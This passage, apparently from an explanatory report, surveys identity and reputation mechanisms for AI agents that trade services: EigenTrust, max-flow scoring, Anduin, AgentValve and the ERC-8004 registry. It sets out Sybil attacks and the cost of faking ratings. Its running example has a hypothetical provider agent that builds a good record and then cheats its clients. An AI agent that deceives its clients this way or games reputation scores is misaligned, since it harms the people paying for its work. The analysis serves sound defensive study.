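Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise a shared identity system, but none has taken on the job. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' digital agency, took an early step on 9 July 2026. It is setting up a focus group on keeping agents identifiable, accountable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). The ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists, so binding rules are not close.

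Companies have moved faster, and many of them stand to gain. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced plans to launch ANS. Its supporters included GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and Infoblox and Cloudflare, which sell services for running them. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, and his article discloses the company's role in ANS. Employees of GoDaddy and Cisco helped write the April draft.

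Identity Digital (2026), another domain-name company, is promoting a rival called DNSid, which links each agent to a verifiable owner. The Linux Foundation also hosts two related projects. Cisco started AGNTCY, which the Linux Foundation (2025) adopted, and Infoblox first developed DNS-AID, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in May.

The domain name system already works on a huge scale, so it is a sensible foundation regardless of who profits from it. But domains are more useful for showing who controls an agent than for limiting each party to one identity. With competing standards, C could also have a bad reputation under DNSid and a clean one under ANS if markets do not share records.

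Other work concerns an agent's authority to act for someone. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys as a replacement for passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that every action should be traceable to a real person who set the agent's limits and can withdraw its authority. He cites payment frameworks from Google and Mastercard as early contributions.

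### The privacy objection

Friedman and Resnick rejected a general ban on anonymity. People in an online support group for AIDS patients may not want their acquaintances to learn of their condition, and whistleblowers and political dissidents also need protection. Personal agents increase the risk to privacy because they act for their owners in many parts of life. If an agent used one permanent identifier, anyone who compared records could connect its owner's purchases, medical questions and job applications.

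Friedman and Resnick's answer was to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. They proposed issuing it with a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. The person creates a new pair of keys and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The person sends the disguised key to an intermediary, in a request signed with their real identity.
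3. The intermediary checks that the person has not already had a pseudonym for this market, then signs the disguised key.
4. The person removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on the new public key.

Other participants can verify the signature, but the intermediary does not know which pseudonym belongs to whom. People can still use disposable names, but others will distrust anyone who does. In the model, everyone therefore chooses a permanent pseudonym, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust.

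The scheme still needs an authority that can recognise real people and refuse second requests. That authority might also guess who owns a pseudonym that appears soon after a request, so users should wait a random time before using theirs. Replacing lost keys gives cheats a way to start afresh, but refusing to replace them shuts out honest people who lose theirs.

Friedman and Resnick suggest that several support groups could share one set of pseudonyms, so that exclusion from one could lead to exclusion from the others. Sharing pseudonyms across more groups gives people more to lose by cheating, but it also links more of each person's activity.

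In *What's in a Name?*, Marx more modestly proposes that people who use pseudonyms in personal communications online should say so. If agents followed the same rule, a client could take more care with an unidentified provider without banning it.

How much privacy is possible depends on what the identity is for. A permanent pseudonym is enough to attach a bad record to a provider or exclude it from a market, but it does not let a client sue or provide the traceability that Shikiar calls for, because even the issuer cannot identify the cheat. A deposit could cover some losses without revealing a name. A market could also require providers to identify the companies behind them, since companies have a weaker claim to privacy, while letting clients and witnesses use one pseudonym each.

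## Scores computed from a network of payments or endorsements

A market that cannot stop a party from creating several identities can still reduce the influence gained from the extra ones. One way is to weight each agent's endorsements by how strongly other agents endorse it. Payments can also serve as endorsements, because a client that pays a provider presumably expects useful work. The endorsements or payments form a network in which each agent links to every agent it has endorsed or paid.

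### EigenTrust

The classic method is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina presented in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003). They designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious participants answered requests with decoy files.

Each agent computes a local score for every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides its local scores by their total so that they add up to 1. This second step, called normalisation, prevents malicious agents from giving their allies enormous scores. The drawback of replacing negative results with zero is that an agent with a bad record gets the same score as a stranger.

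Suppose that three agents, P, Q and R, have all hired one another:

| Rating | Good jobs | Bad jobs | Local score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P of Q | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| P of R | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Q of P | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Q of R | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| R of P | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| R of Q | 1 | 3 | −2, so 0 | 0 |

Each of the three agents starts with a third of the total trust. In each round, each agent passes its trust to the others in proportion to its normalised scores for them, so P receives half of Q's trust and all of R's. After one round, P has 0.50 and the others have 0.25 each. After more rounds, the scores settle at about 0.42 for P, 0.32 for Q and 0.26 for R. Each round multiplies the list of trust scores t by Cᵀ, the table of normalised scores with its rows and columns swapped. The final list is an eigenvector of Cᵀ, which here means that multiplying it by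 Cᵀ again leaves it unchanged.

This basic version fails against a group whose members endorse only each other. If Q and R did so, they would hold all the trust after one round and P would have none. EigenTrust therefore sends a fixed share a of all trust back to a few pre-trusted agents in every round:

new t = (1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p

Here p divides the returned trust among the pre-trusted agents. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and stress that none can belong to a malicious group. If one did, the formula would send trust to that group in every round.

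In one of their simulations, 63 good agents, three of them pre-trusted, shared a network with malicious agents that acted independently. Even when the malicious agents made up 70% of the network, only about 10% of downloads were bad, and about 5% would have been bad anyway because of good agents' mistakes. That result assumes the network computes the scores correctly. In the full design, several other agents compute each agent's score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a group that controls more than 40% of the network could influence the results. Kamvar and colleagues thought such a group unlikely unless one attacker created thousands of identities, and proposed charging for entry to prevent that.

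In a recent simulation with 100 agents, EigenTrust's resistance to attack depended heavily on which agents were pre-trusted. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested it against a malicious group that worked in a single field. Attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time with five honest pre-trusted agents and 23.0% of the time when EigenTrust pre-trusted everyone equally. When providers were chosen at random, the rate was 14.1%.

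Attackers then built up a reputation for writing code and used it to sell bad security reviews. Even with its pre-trusted agents, EigenTrust did worse (37.6%) than random choice (21.8%). A version with linked scores for each field, plus fines for proven fraud, reduced the figure to 2.9%. Without the fines it was 33.3%, so most of the improvement depended on proof of bad work, which the simulation supplied. The fraud detector also had a false-positive rate of 55%, far too high for a system that takes agents' deposits.

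### Why a universal score cannot resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can fully resist false identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged (Traupman). EigenTrust is symmetric when it has no pre-trusted agents or pre-trusts everyone equally.

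The proof builds a mirror image of the network. In the example, P outranks R. R can invent copies of the other two agents, P′ and Q′, and have them endorse each other and R exactly as the originals do. R also splits its own endorsement equally between P and P′. The network is now symmetrical around R, so any symmetric formula the market uses must rank P′, which R controls, level with P.

Under basic EigenTrust, R does even better. Its score stays at 0.26, but P's falls to 0.21 and Q's to 0.16, so R moves from last place to first.

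The theorem assumes that the score gives at least some agents different values, since a score that is the same for everyone cannot be manipulated but is useless. It also assumes that the attacker can see the network, create as many identities and links as it needs, and benefit when any of its identities ranks highly. Copying a network of three agents is trivial, but copying a market of 50,000 could be expensive if each identity cost money. The theorem proves that an attack always exists under these conditions, but it does not show how much the attack would cost.

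Pre-trusted agents make EigenTrust asymmetric, so the theorem no longer applies, but an agent can still raise its score by creating false identities. Suppose P is pre-trusted and a is 0.2. With honest ratings, R has the lowest score, 0.22. If R creates one false identity and the two endorse only each other, R rises to 0.32 and overtakes P, which falls to 0.26. In each round, R and its false identity lose a fifth of their trust and pass the rest back and forth.

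### Maximum flow from one client's viewpoint

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which scores measured from one agent's viewpoint do resist false identities. These scores start from a fixed point, the client, which an attacker cannot copy. One such score is the maximum flow from the client to a provider. If each link were a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust or money it represents, the provider's score would be the most water that could flow to it from the client through the whole network.

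A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the client from the provider. The maximum flow between them equals the total capacity of the cut with the lowest capacity. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives an example in which two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to a malicious one. The malicious agent can create any number of identities and connect them with links of capacity 1,000, but at most 20 units can reach them from the honest agents. To increase that amount, it has to persuade an honest agent to trust it more.

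The limit applies to the total flow, but a ranking scores each provider separately. A thousand false providers behind the same cut could each score 20 and fill the top of the list. Maximum flow also doesn't prevent an agent from lowering a rival's score by withdrawing an endorsement that carried trust to that rival.

In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that a reputation system cannot be generalisable, trustless and Sybil resistant at the same time. Their design aims to limit what attackers gain from false identities rather than prevent the attacks altogether.

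In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove proposed Bazaar, an earlier system that applied maximum flow to online marketplaces. Before a purchase, it checked whether the flow from buyer to seller, based on past trade, was large enough to cover the price. It reserved that capacity during the sale and removed it if the buyer reported fraud. Bazaar is unrelated to x402 Bazaar, a current directory of online services that accept x402 payments.

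### x402 payments and Anduin

x402 is a protocol that lets a program pay for an ordinary web request. It takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and works as follows:

1. The client requests a service.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The client repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Most payments use USDC, a digital token designed to keep the value of one US dollar.

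Payments don't require opening an account or filling in a checkout form, and the ledger records who paid whom. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether these records alone could support a trust score. The dataset contained 66.1 million payments from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers over the 157 days to 26 August 2026. The payments totalled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

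Anduin scores each new provider using three-link routes from the client to that provider. Each route runs from the client to a provider it has already paid, then to another client of that provider (a "fellow client"), and then to a new provider that the fellow client has paid.

Suppose the client has paid $4 to a provider it knows. One fellow client has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one. Another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to rate the new provider:

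- The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. Everything has to pass through the client's own $4 link, so the rating is 4.
- The summed rating considers each fellow client separately. The first contributes 4, because the client's link still limits it, and the second contributes 1. The rating is 5.
- The amplified rating multiplies the client's $4 link by the number of fellow clients who have paid both providers. This raises its capacity to $8. The fellow clients could carry $9 between them, so the rating is 8.

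The plain flow rating often reaches the limit set by the client's own spending. In tests, it produced ties between providers for 78% of buyers. The other two ratings are meant to break these ties.

All three ratings have a useful upper limit. Suppose an attacker spends m dollars at providers that the client knows, divides this spending among any number of false clients, and has them all pay its own provider. That provider's rating cannot exceed m, because every route to it must cross a link between a known provider and a false client, and those links have a total capacity of m. The amplified rating enlarges only the links that come before these, and under the summed rating no false client can contribute more than it paid the known providers.

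### What it costs to mislead Anduin

Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked them against what buyers did in the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in that time, and only 813 paid an established provider that was new to them. These 813 buyers, who made up the test group, had spent a total of $41,331, about 1% of all spending in the 90 days.

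For each buyer, the researchers checked whether a rating ranked the provider the buyer chose next first among an average of 381 candidates. They then added a malicious provider and calculated the cheapest way to raise it to a given rank. The table compares Anduin's ratings with three simpler ones. Collaborative filtering, which online shops use for recommendations, counts how many fellow clients have paid a provider.

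| Rating | Correct first choice | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Fellow clients' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

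The amplified rating is about as accurate as collaborative filtering and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Other ways of weighting the payments raised its accuracy slightly, to 23.6%. Counting the days on which a client had paid a provider gave 25.5%. Ramji and colleagues did not estimate the cost of attacking that version, because an attacker would have to spend time as well as money.

Ranking providers by overall usage seems the safest by one measure, because an attacker would have to pay 12.8 million transaction fees to overtake the busiest provider. That protection soon disappears below first place. Ratings that anyone can post cost even less to distort. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* puts the cost of lifting a typical agent's score past a trust threshold on the public registry ERC-8004 at under a cent on two of three blockchains.

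The $8,259 is 20% of the test group's total spending, but the protection is uneven. Ranking first for the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs an attacker $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The attacker only has to beat the best honest candidate's rating, which can be low even when the buyer spends a lot. The same attack on collaborative filtering costs $1.86.

The attacker may also get more for its money than these figures indicate. Under Ramji and colleagues' assumptions, payments between the attacker's own accounts cost only a fee of about two cents each. Once its false clients have spent enough at known providers to win first place, they can fill the top ten at little extra cost by paying ten of the attacker's providers instead of one. The calculation also treats money spent at honest providers as lost, but the attacker receives their services in return, so much of the attack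 would be free if it needed those services anyway.

### What payment records miss

Anduin's accuracy test measures whether a buyer chose a provider, not whether the provider did good work. The payment record is the same whether the provider delivers a botched customer table or a clean one. More than half of the links between buyers and providers consisted of a single payment, and some of those buyers may have left because they were disappointed. Buyers may also have picked a provider because a listing service listed it first. To measure quality, the researchers would have needed evidence such as refunds, complaints or test results.

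The upper limit on an attacker's rating depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the attacker controls none of the providers the client has already paid. An attacker could get around this by offering a genuine one-cent service and waiting until many clients have paid for it. The attacker's false clients could then pay that same provider, and the attacker would get the money back.

The proof's other assumption is that no honest client has ever paid the provider the attacker is promoting. It therefore doesn't cover Provider C, which has cleaned many tables well. If C began to cheat, the payments it had already received would continue to support its rating until they passed out of the 90-day window, and payments from the clients it was cheating would raise the rating further. Anduin therefore doesn't protect against the exit strategies that worked well in Kerr and Cohen's simulations.

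A client has no ratings until it makes its first payment, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that new clients begin with a curated list of providers. A new provider has no rating until a fellow client pays it, so A would still need someone to take the first risk. Agents that share a wallet also distort the ratings, since their purchases look like those of one client.

Ramji and colleagues did this work at Circle, the payments company behind USDC, which benefits if agents trade more in USDC. The underlying payments are public, so others can check the figures. But the researchers designed both Anduin and the attacks on it. The 813 buyers were also unusually active in a market where most buyers soon stopped paying anyone, so it is unclear whether the accuracy would hold for other buyers.

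### AgentValve's spending limits

Zhang, Luo and Kate's AgentValve, from October 2026, builds on the older Bazaar system. Instead of ranking providers, it decides whether a client may make a particular payment. Every link has a capacity in dollars or another currency, which represents how much one agent is prepared to risk on another. A payment goes through as follows:

1. The client, or a service working for it, finds one or more paths to the provider with enough spare capacity to cover the price.
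2. A program on the blockchain checks the paths, sends the money to the provider and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link used.
3. The client gives feedback. A positive report releases the reserved capacity and adds the price of the job to the client's direct link to the provider. A neutral report only releases the capacity, and a negative one destroys it.
4. If the client says nothing before a deadline, the program treats its silence as neutral.

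No two payments can use the same capacity at once, so the amount that honest clients have at risk with malicious providers cannot exceed the capacity of the links between the two groups. All of an attacker's identities share this limit, which avoids the weakness of separate rankings. However, the provider holds the money from the start, without escrow, and a negative report does not bring it back.

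AgentValve needs a few honest agents to supply the first links, much as EigenTrust needs pre-trusted ones. A new provider pays a non-refundable fee and receives capacity equal to that fee from one of these honest agents. A provider that cheats and then abandons its identity must therefore pay again each time it starts over.

The limit would partly protect a client from a provider that builds trust on small jobs. Suppose C joins with $40 of capacity and cleans twenty tables for the same client at $40 each, and the client is satisfied each time. The client's direct link to C grows to $800. AgentValve would then refuse a $2,000 job but allow an $800 one. If careful work costs three quarters of the price, C could save $600 by cheating on the $800 job, far more than the $90 that its record on $40 jobs was worth.

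Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit covers the money at risk at one moment, not total losses over time. If the client notices nothing wrong before the deadline, the capacity is restored and C can cheat for the same amount again. If the client mistakenly gives positive feedback, C's limit rises. For work such as data cleaning, where errors may take weeks to appear, a short deadline provides little protection, but a longer one ties up capacity that honest agents need.

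#### Attacks by malicious clients

A malicious client can also use negative feedback to destroy capacity between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by restricting the length of each path. If a path can have at most H links, the total capacity destroyed is at most H − 1 times what malicious clients have paid honest providers. With H = 6, $100 of payments could destroy at most $500 of capacity. The attacker's net cost may be less than the amount it paid, since it also receives services and perhaps refunds.

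The attacker can also block capacity without destroying it. It can send a payment through honest agents to one of its own identities, withhold feedback until the deadline, and then repeat this. The money comes back each time, so the attacker pays only the transaction fees. Zhang and colleagues suggest shorter paths and limits on simultaneous requests, but leave a full solution to future work.

#### How AgentValve performed

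In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit, but under two simple global scores it grew in proportion to the number of identities. This mainly confirms that the program follows the theorem, since the researchers held the capacity between honest and malicious agents fixed. On an artificial network built for the worst case, malicious clients destroyed exactly H − 1 times what they had paid. On a network based on real Ethereum transfers, this ratio averaged 3.6 at H = 8, below the theoretical limit of 7.

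Trust links were also scarce in the Ethereum network, which had 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links, based on transfers between January and August 2026. Zhang and colleagues generously assumed that every transfer had satisfied its sender, yet fewer than 2% of ordered pairs of owners had any path from the first to the second. They sampled 100 requests from pairs with a path, with payments of up to about $12. The network could not carry 44 of these payments, however many paths were allowed and however long they were. AgentValve approved 41 of the 100 when it allowed up to six links per path and four paths per payment. Under the same limits, it approved 85% on a much denser artificial network of 8,192 agents.

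A sparse network is also fragile. When the researchers removed the most important link from the Ethereum network, 12% of the connected pairs lost their connection. Removing 50 links disconnected about half of the pairs.

Checking and making a payment over a direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 at the Ethereum prices used in the calculation, and longer routes cost more. The direct-link cost would add little to a $40 cleaning job, but it is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment.

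## A public reputation registry in use: ERC-8004

Payments show which providers clients chose, but not what clients thought of the work. ERC-8004, a standard titled "Trustless Agents", lets clients publish their opinions. It defines programs on Ethereum and compatible blockchains through which anyone can register an agent or rate one. The registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and about four days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, where fees are much lower.

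For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 ratings on these three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. This is probably most of the system, since *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking agents' records, counts about 200,000 agents and 194,000 ratings on more than 23 blockchains.

### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token in the NFT format used for digital collectibles. The token links to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that contains the agent's name, description and service addresses. Ratings are attached to the token's number, so if the owner sells the token, the ratings go with it. Provider C could therefore get a good record by buying an agent that already has one.

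The reputation registry holds clients' ratings.

The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks. In Ethereum's draft, a provider asks a validator to check a job, and the validator returns a number from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job or examine a cryptographic proof or hardware attestation. Because the provider chooses the validator, the client must decide whether to trust it. The blockchain can't decide this for the client because, as *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* points out, it cannot determine whether a language model's reasoning is correct. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in operation on the three blockchains by 13 May, so clients could rely only on identities and opinions.

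### What one rating contains

A rating of provider A by the retailer's agent might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The provider's number | 4021 |
| Client | The account that sends the rating | The retailer's account |
| Value and decimals | A positive or negative whole number of up to 10^38, and the position of the decimal point | 8750 with 2 decimals, meaning 87.5 |
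| Two tags | Any words that describe what the value measures | "quality", "data-cleaning" |
| Service address | The service that the client used | A's web address |
| File link and hash | Optional details, such as proof of payment, and a digital fingerprint of the file | A file with the task number |

The service address, file link and hash go only into the blockchain's event log, which people can search but other blockchain programs cannot read. A client can later revoke a rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. Anyone can reply to a rating, for example to show that the provider gave a refund.

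The registry bars only an agent's registered owner, and any operators the owner has authorised, from rating that agent. Anyone else can rate it as often as they like, even if they have never hired it. C's owner can get around the rule by opening another account.

Ethereum's draft of ERC-8004 had two more restrictions, which were removed before the launch. Scores had to be between 0 and 100, and a client needed the provider's signed permission to leave one. Requiring permission would have protected honest providers from false criticism by strangers, but C could still have given permission to its own false clients.

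Actual ratings can be very uninformative. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 14645 on Ethereum has a value of 80, no tags and a comment that praises the standard without mentioning the agent. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 1380 on Base has a value of 100 and a similar comment. For this rating, the website also shows a warning that the file doesn't match its hash.

### What the standard leaves to others

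ERC-8004 deliberately has no official score. A program can request an average, but it must list the clients whose ratings should count, and it can also filter by tag. Ethernal, a blockchain software company, considers the reputation registry the standard's most consequential design choice. The standard's first draft, from August 2025, already assigned complex reputation calculations to services outside the blockchain. The standard also leaves payments, and rewards and penalties for validators, to other systems.

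The standard's designers acknowledged in their later draft that false identities can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. They described the protocol's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and expected others to build scoring systems on top, for example by rating the reviewers. A participant in Ethereum's public discussion objected that the promise of dealings "without pre-existing trust" implies that the protocol handles trust, when it only records a value.

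Choosing whose ratings to count works well for a client that already knows some reviewers. If the retailer counts only the ratings of five business partners, a stranger's false identities have no effect. But the average rated agent on Ethereum has two ratings, so the partners have probably never rated the provider that the retailer is considering.

Some websites already apply their own filters. Quicknode (2026) calculates a score only from unrevoked ratings that are between 0 and 100 and have a tag on its approved list. This excludes extreme values and unrelated measurements, but a false rating of 100 with an approved tag would still count.

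### Mostly empty registrations

Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service, or roughly 12,000 of 173,473 agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. Most BSC agents had a valid file, but 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BSC, used the same one-line description of a trading agent.

The number of useful agents may be even lower than 12,000, because the researchers counted declared services without hiring the agents to test them.

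Many empty registrations may be harmless. An owner can reserve a number before an agent is ready, and some platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. But agents without a file seldom get one later. Of the Ethereum agents that added a file after registering, 92% did so within a day.

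### Four requirements for a trust score

Xiong and colleagues argue that an average of these ratings could serve as a trust score only if it met four conditions:

- Commensurability: the values in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- Robustness: a few dishonest ratings cannot move the score as far as they like.
- Groundedness: each rating reflects a real and verifiable interaction between the client and the agent.
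- Economic soundness: manipulating the score costs more than an attacker can gain from it.

They conclude that the registry, as launched, met none of them.

#### Different scales

SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, written for developers, shows how the common format can mislead. A response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560 are both recorded as 560, although a client wants response time to be low and revenue to be high. Averaging an agent's quality rating of 80, uptime of 99.77% and revenue of $560 would give about 247.

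The data contain many such mixtures. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these recorded revenue. Another 2,946 ratings on Base were tagged "trade" and had a value of 0. Even ratings with the same tag can use different scales. The 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review" combined scores out of 5 with scores out of 100, so a perfect 5 would lower an agent's average.

#### One rating against 1,552

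Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an attacker wants to change the average to τ. If values have no practical limit, a single rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

is enough. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. To bring that to zero, an attacker would submit 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. The registry would accept a value far larger than this.

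If every value had to lie between 0 and 100, the attacker would need more ratings. Adding k ratings of 100 raises the average to at least τ when

k ≥ n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

An agent with ten ratings averaging 60 would need 10 × 30/10 = 30 top ratings to reach an average of 90. Lowering the average of n ratings from m to τ takes at least n × (m − τ)/τ ratings of zero, so 171 zeros would bring the most-rated agent below 90.

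The cap helps only a little, because most agents have few ratings for an attacker to outweigh. Rated agents average 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. The attacker can do this from one account, since the registry doesn't limit repeat ratings. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

#### Ratings without transactions

A rating's file can include proof of payment or a reference to a task, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC had neither. Some clients may have hired an agent without including the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made a USDC payment of the kind x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

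This test can overcount clients because it includes reviewers who paid only some other provider. It can also miss genuine clients who paid from a different account, paid in another currency or used a free service. A rating can also be useful without a purchase. For example, a monitoring service that checks every hour whether an agent responds has no reason to pay for a job.

Missing registration files are harder to explain innocently. The researchers could not retrieve a file for 877 of the 1,559 rated agents on Ethereum. Some files may have disappeared after the agents were rated, but a client would have struggled to find and hire an agent that never had one.

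#### The price of a false rating

The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum. On all three blockchains, one rating was enough to move the median agent past a threshold of 90, so these figures are also the median cost of manipulation. At Base's prices, the 30 ratings in the capped example would cost 8 cents, and the 171 zeros would cost 46 cents.

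The researchers compared the cost of a false rating on Base with the payments that agents received. Among agents whose payments they could identify, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times that cost. The comparison is rough because an agent's past income is not what an attacker would earn by changing the agent's score. The margin could be much wider for a provider like C, whose $30 gain from one cosmetic edit would pay for about 11,000 false ratings.

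An attack is profitable only if clients act on the scores. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether manipulated ratings changed clients' choices or cost them money, so the amount of harm is unknown.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay its first fee, and the ledger shows which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it. They grouped reviewers with the same funding source, even across blockchains, and flagged them as suspected false identities. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings and counted the agents that still had ratings.

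| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents left without a rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Another 164 agents on Ethereum had ratings from both flagged and unflagged reviewers. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points. Among agents that declared a service, the median drop was 15.9 points. The researchers interpret this larger drop as a sign that attackers concentrated on the agents clients were most likely to choose.

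The largest groups behaved like automated campaigns. On BSC, 20 accounts funded by the same source wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine accounts wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of those were perfect scores. On Base, one operator used a blockchain program to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction.

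#### How reliable the flags are

Two reviewers with the same funder may be different people. Many people get their first currency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. A platform may also give new users a little money for fees. The study excludes blockchain programs as funders but not ordinary accounts that belong to exchanges or platforms, so it could flag honest strangers who use the same exchange.

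The exclusion would also make the basic rule miss accounts it should catch, such as the 80 on Base, which received their money through a program. The researchers found these accounts by separately tracing who had operated the program.

The flags seem most reliable on BSC and least reliable on Ethereum, based on how many ratings reviewers wrote. On BSC, flagged reviewers wrote about 630 ratings each and unflagged reviewers about 35. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote fewer than three each and unflagged reviewers about eleven. An account that leaves two ratings might be an attacker's disposable identity, but it might also belong to an occasional user.

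Ratings with proof of payment raise a similar doubt. On Base, 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues infer from this that reviewers can attach anything they like, since the registry doesn't verify the proof. However, 669 of the ratings on Base quoted an x402 payment code, and they were able to match each code to a real payment. All but one of those payments went into a single shared escrow account, so the ledger doesn't show which agent the client was paying for. Some may have been genuine purchases by reviewers the method wrongly flagged, while others may have been payments an attacker made to itself.

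The exact shares of false reviewers are therefore uncertain, especially on Ethereum. But the findings about scales, extreme values, missing evidence and fees do not depend on the flags, and they are enough to show that the plain average is unsafe.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend the following changes:

- Define a single test of whether an agent is live, and hide inactive registrations from searches.
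- Give every tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, and create one standard tag for overall quality.
- Replace the plain average with a median, or with a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest values, and limit each reviewer's influence.
- Require evidence of a payment or a verified task, or at least count ratings with and without evidence separately.
- Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise, for example with a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.
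- Provide a default defence against false identities, such as a limit on the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder.

The first two mostly require agreeing on definitions, and some developers have already made similar changes. Nuwa's modified version of the registry forces values into the range from 0 to 100, and a service called Helixa calculates its own score instead of using the plain average. These changes help only the clients that use them, so the researchers want them in the standard itself.

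A median would stop one extreme value from deciding the result, but an attacker could still outvote the honest reviewers. Overturning the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings would take about as many false ratings. The fees on Base would be a little over $4, plus the cost of setting up the accounts if each could rate only once. For the typical agent, a handful of false ratings would be enough.

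Ramji and colleagues estimate that proof of payment would add only about two cents to the cost of a false rating if the attacker paid its own provider. Weighting reviews by the amount paid has the same weakness unless the score also limits how much influence can flow from honest clients to the attacker. Requiring payment would also exclude honest monitoring services.

Deposits would deter false reviews more strongly, but they could discourage genuine ones. The median x402 payment is one cent, and few clients would risk a deposit to review a purchase that small. A limit for each funder would stop the simplest campaigns, but attackers could fund their accounts through several exchanges. Honest customers of the same exchange would also have to share one limit.

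Xiong and colleagues advise against combining scores from different blockchains until each has reliable ratings and agents can prove that their identities belong to the same agent. Otherwise, an attacker could build a reputation wherever ratings were cheapest and use it everywhere. For now, an agent can list its other registrations in its file, but nobody verifies the list. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes its author's agent, which has a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains.

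## Checking the work and holding the payment

A client that pays only for work that has passed a check needs a provider's record less, so false ratings harm it less. But someone has to judge the work, and someone has to hold the money until the check is done.

### Why two strangers need a third party

Suppose provider A has finished cleaning the table and the retailer's agent has $40 ready. Whichever side goes first can be cheated, because the other can then keep both the table and the money. Exchanging them in small pieces only moves the problem to the last piece.

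Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, call an exchange fair if no honest party can lose anything valuable, whatever the other one does. They also require that the deal goes through when both sides are honest and want it, and that every honest party eventually learns the outcome. In 1980 Even and Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot achieve this alone. The proof is by contradiction:

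1. Assume that a fair protocol exists. It consists of rounds of messages, and in some round n the retailer first receives enough to use the table.
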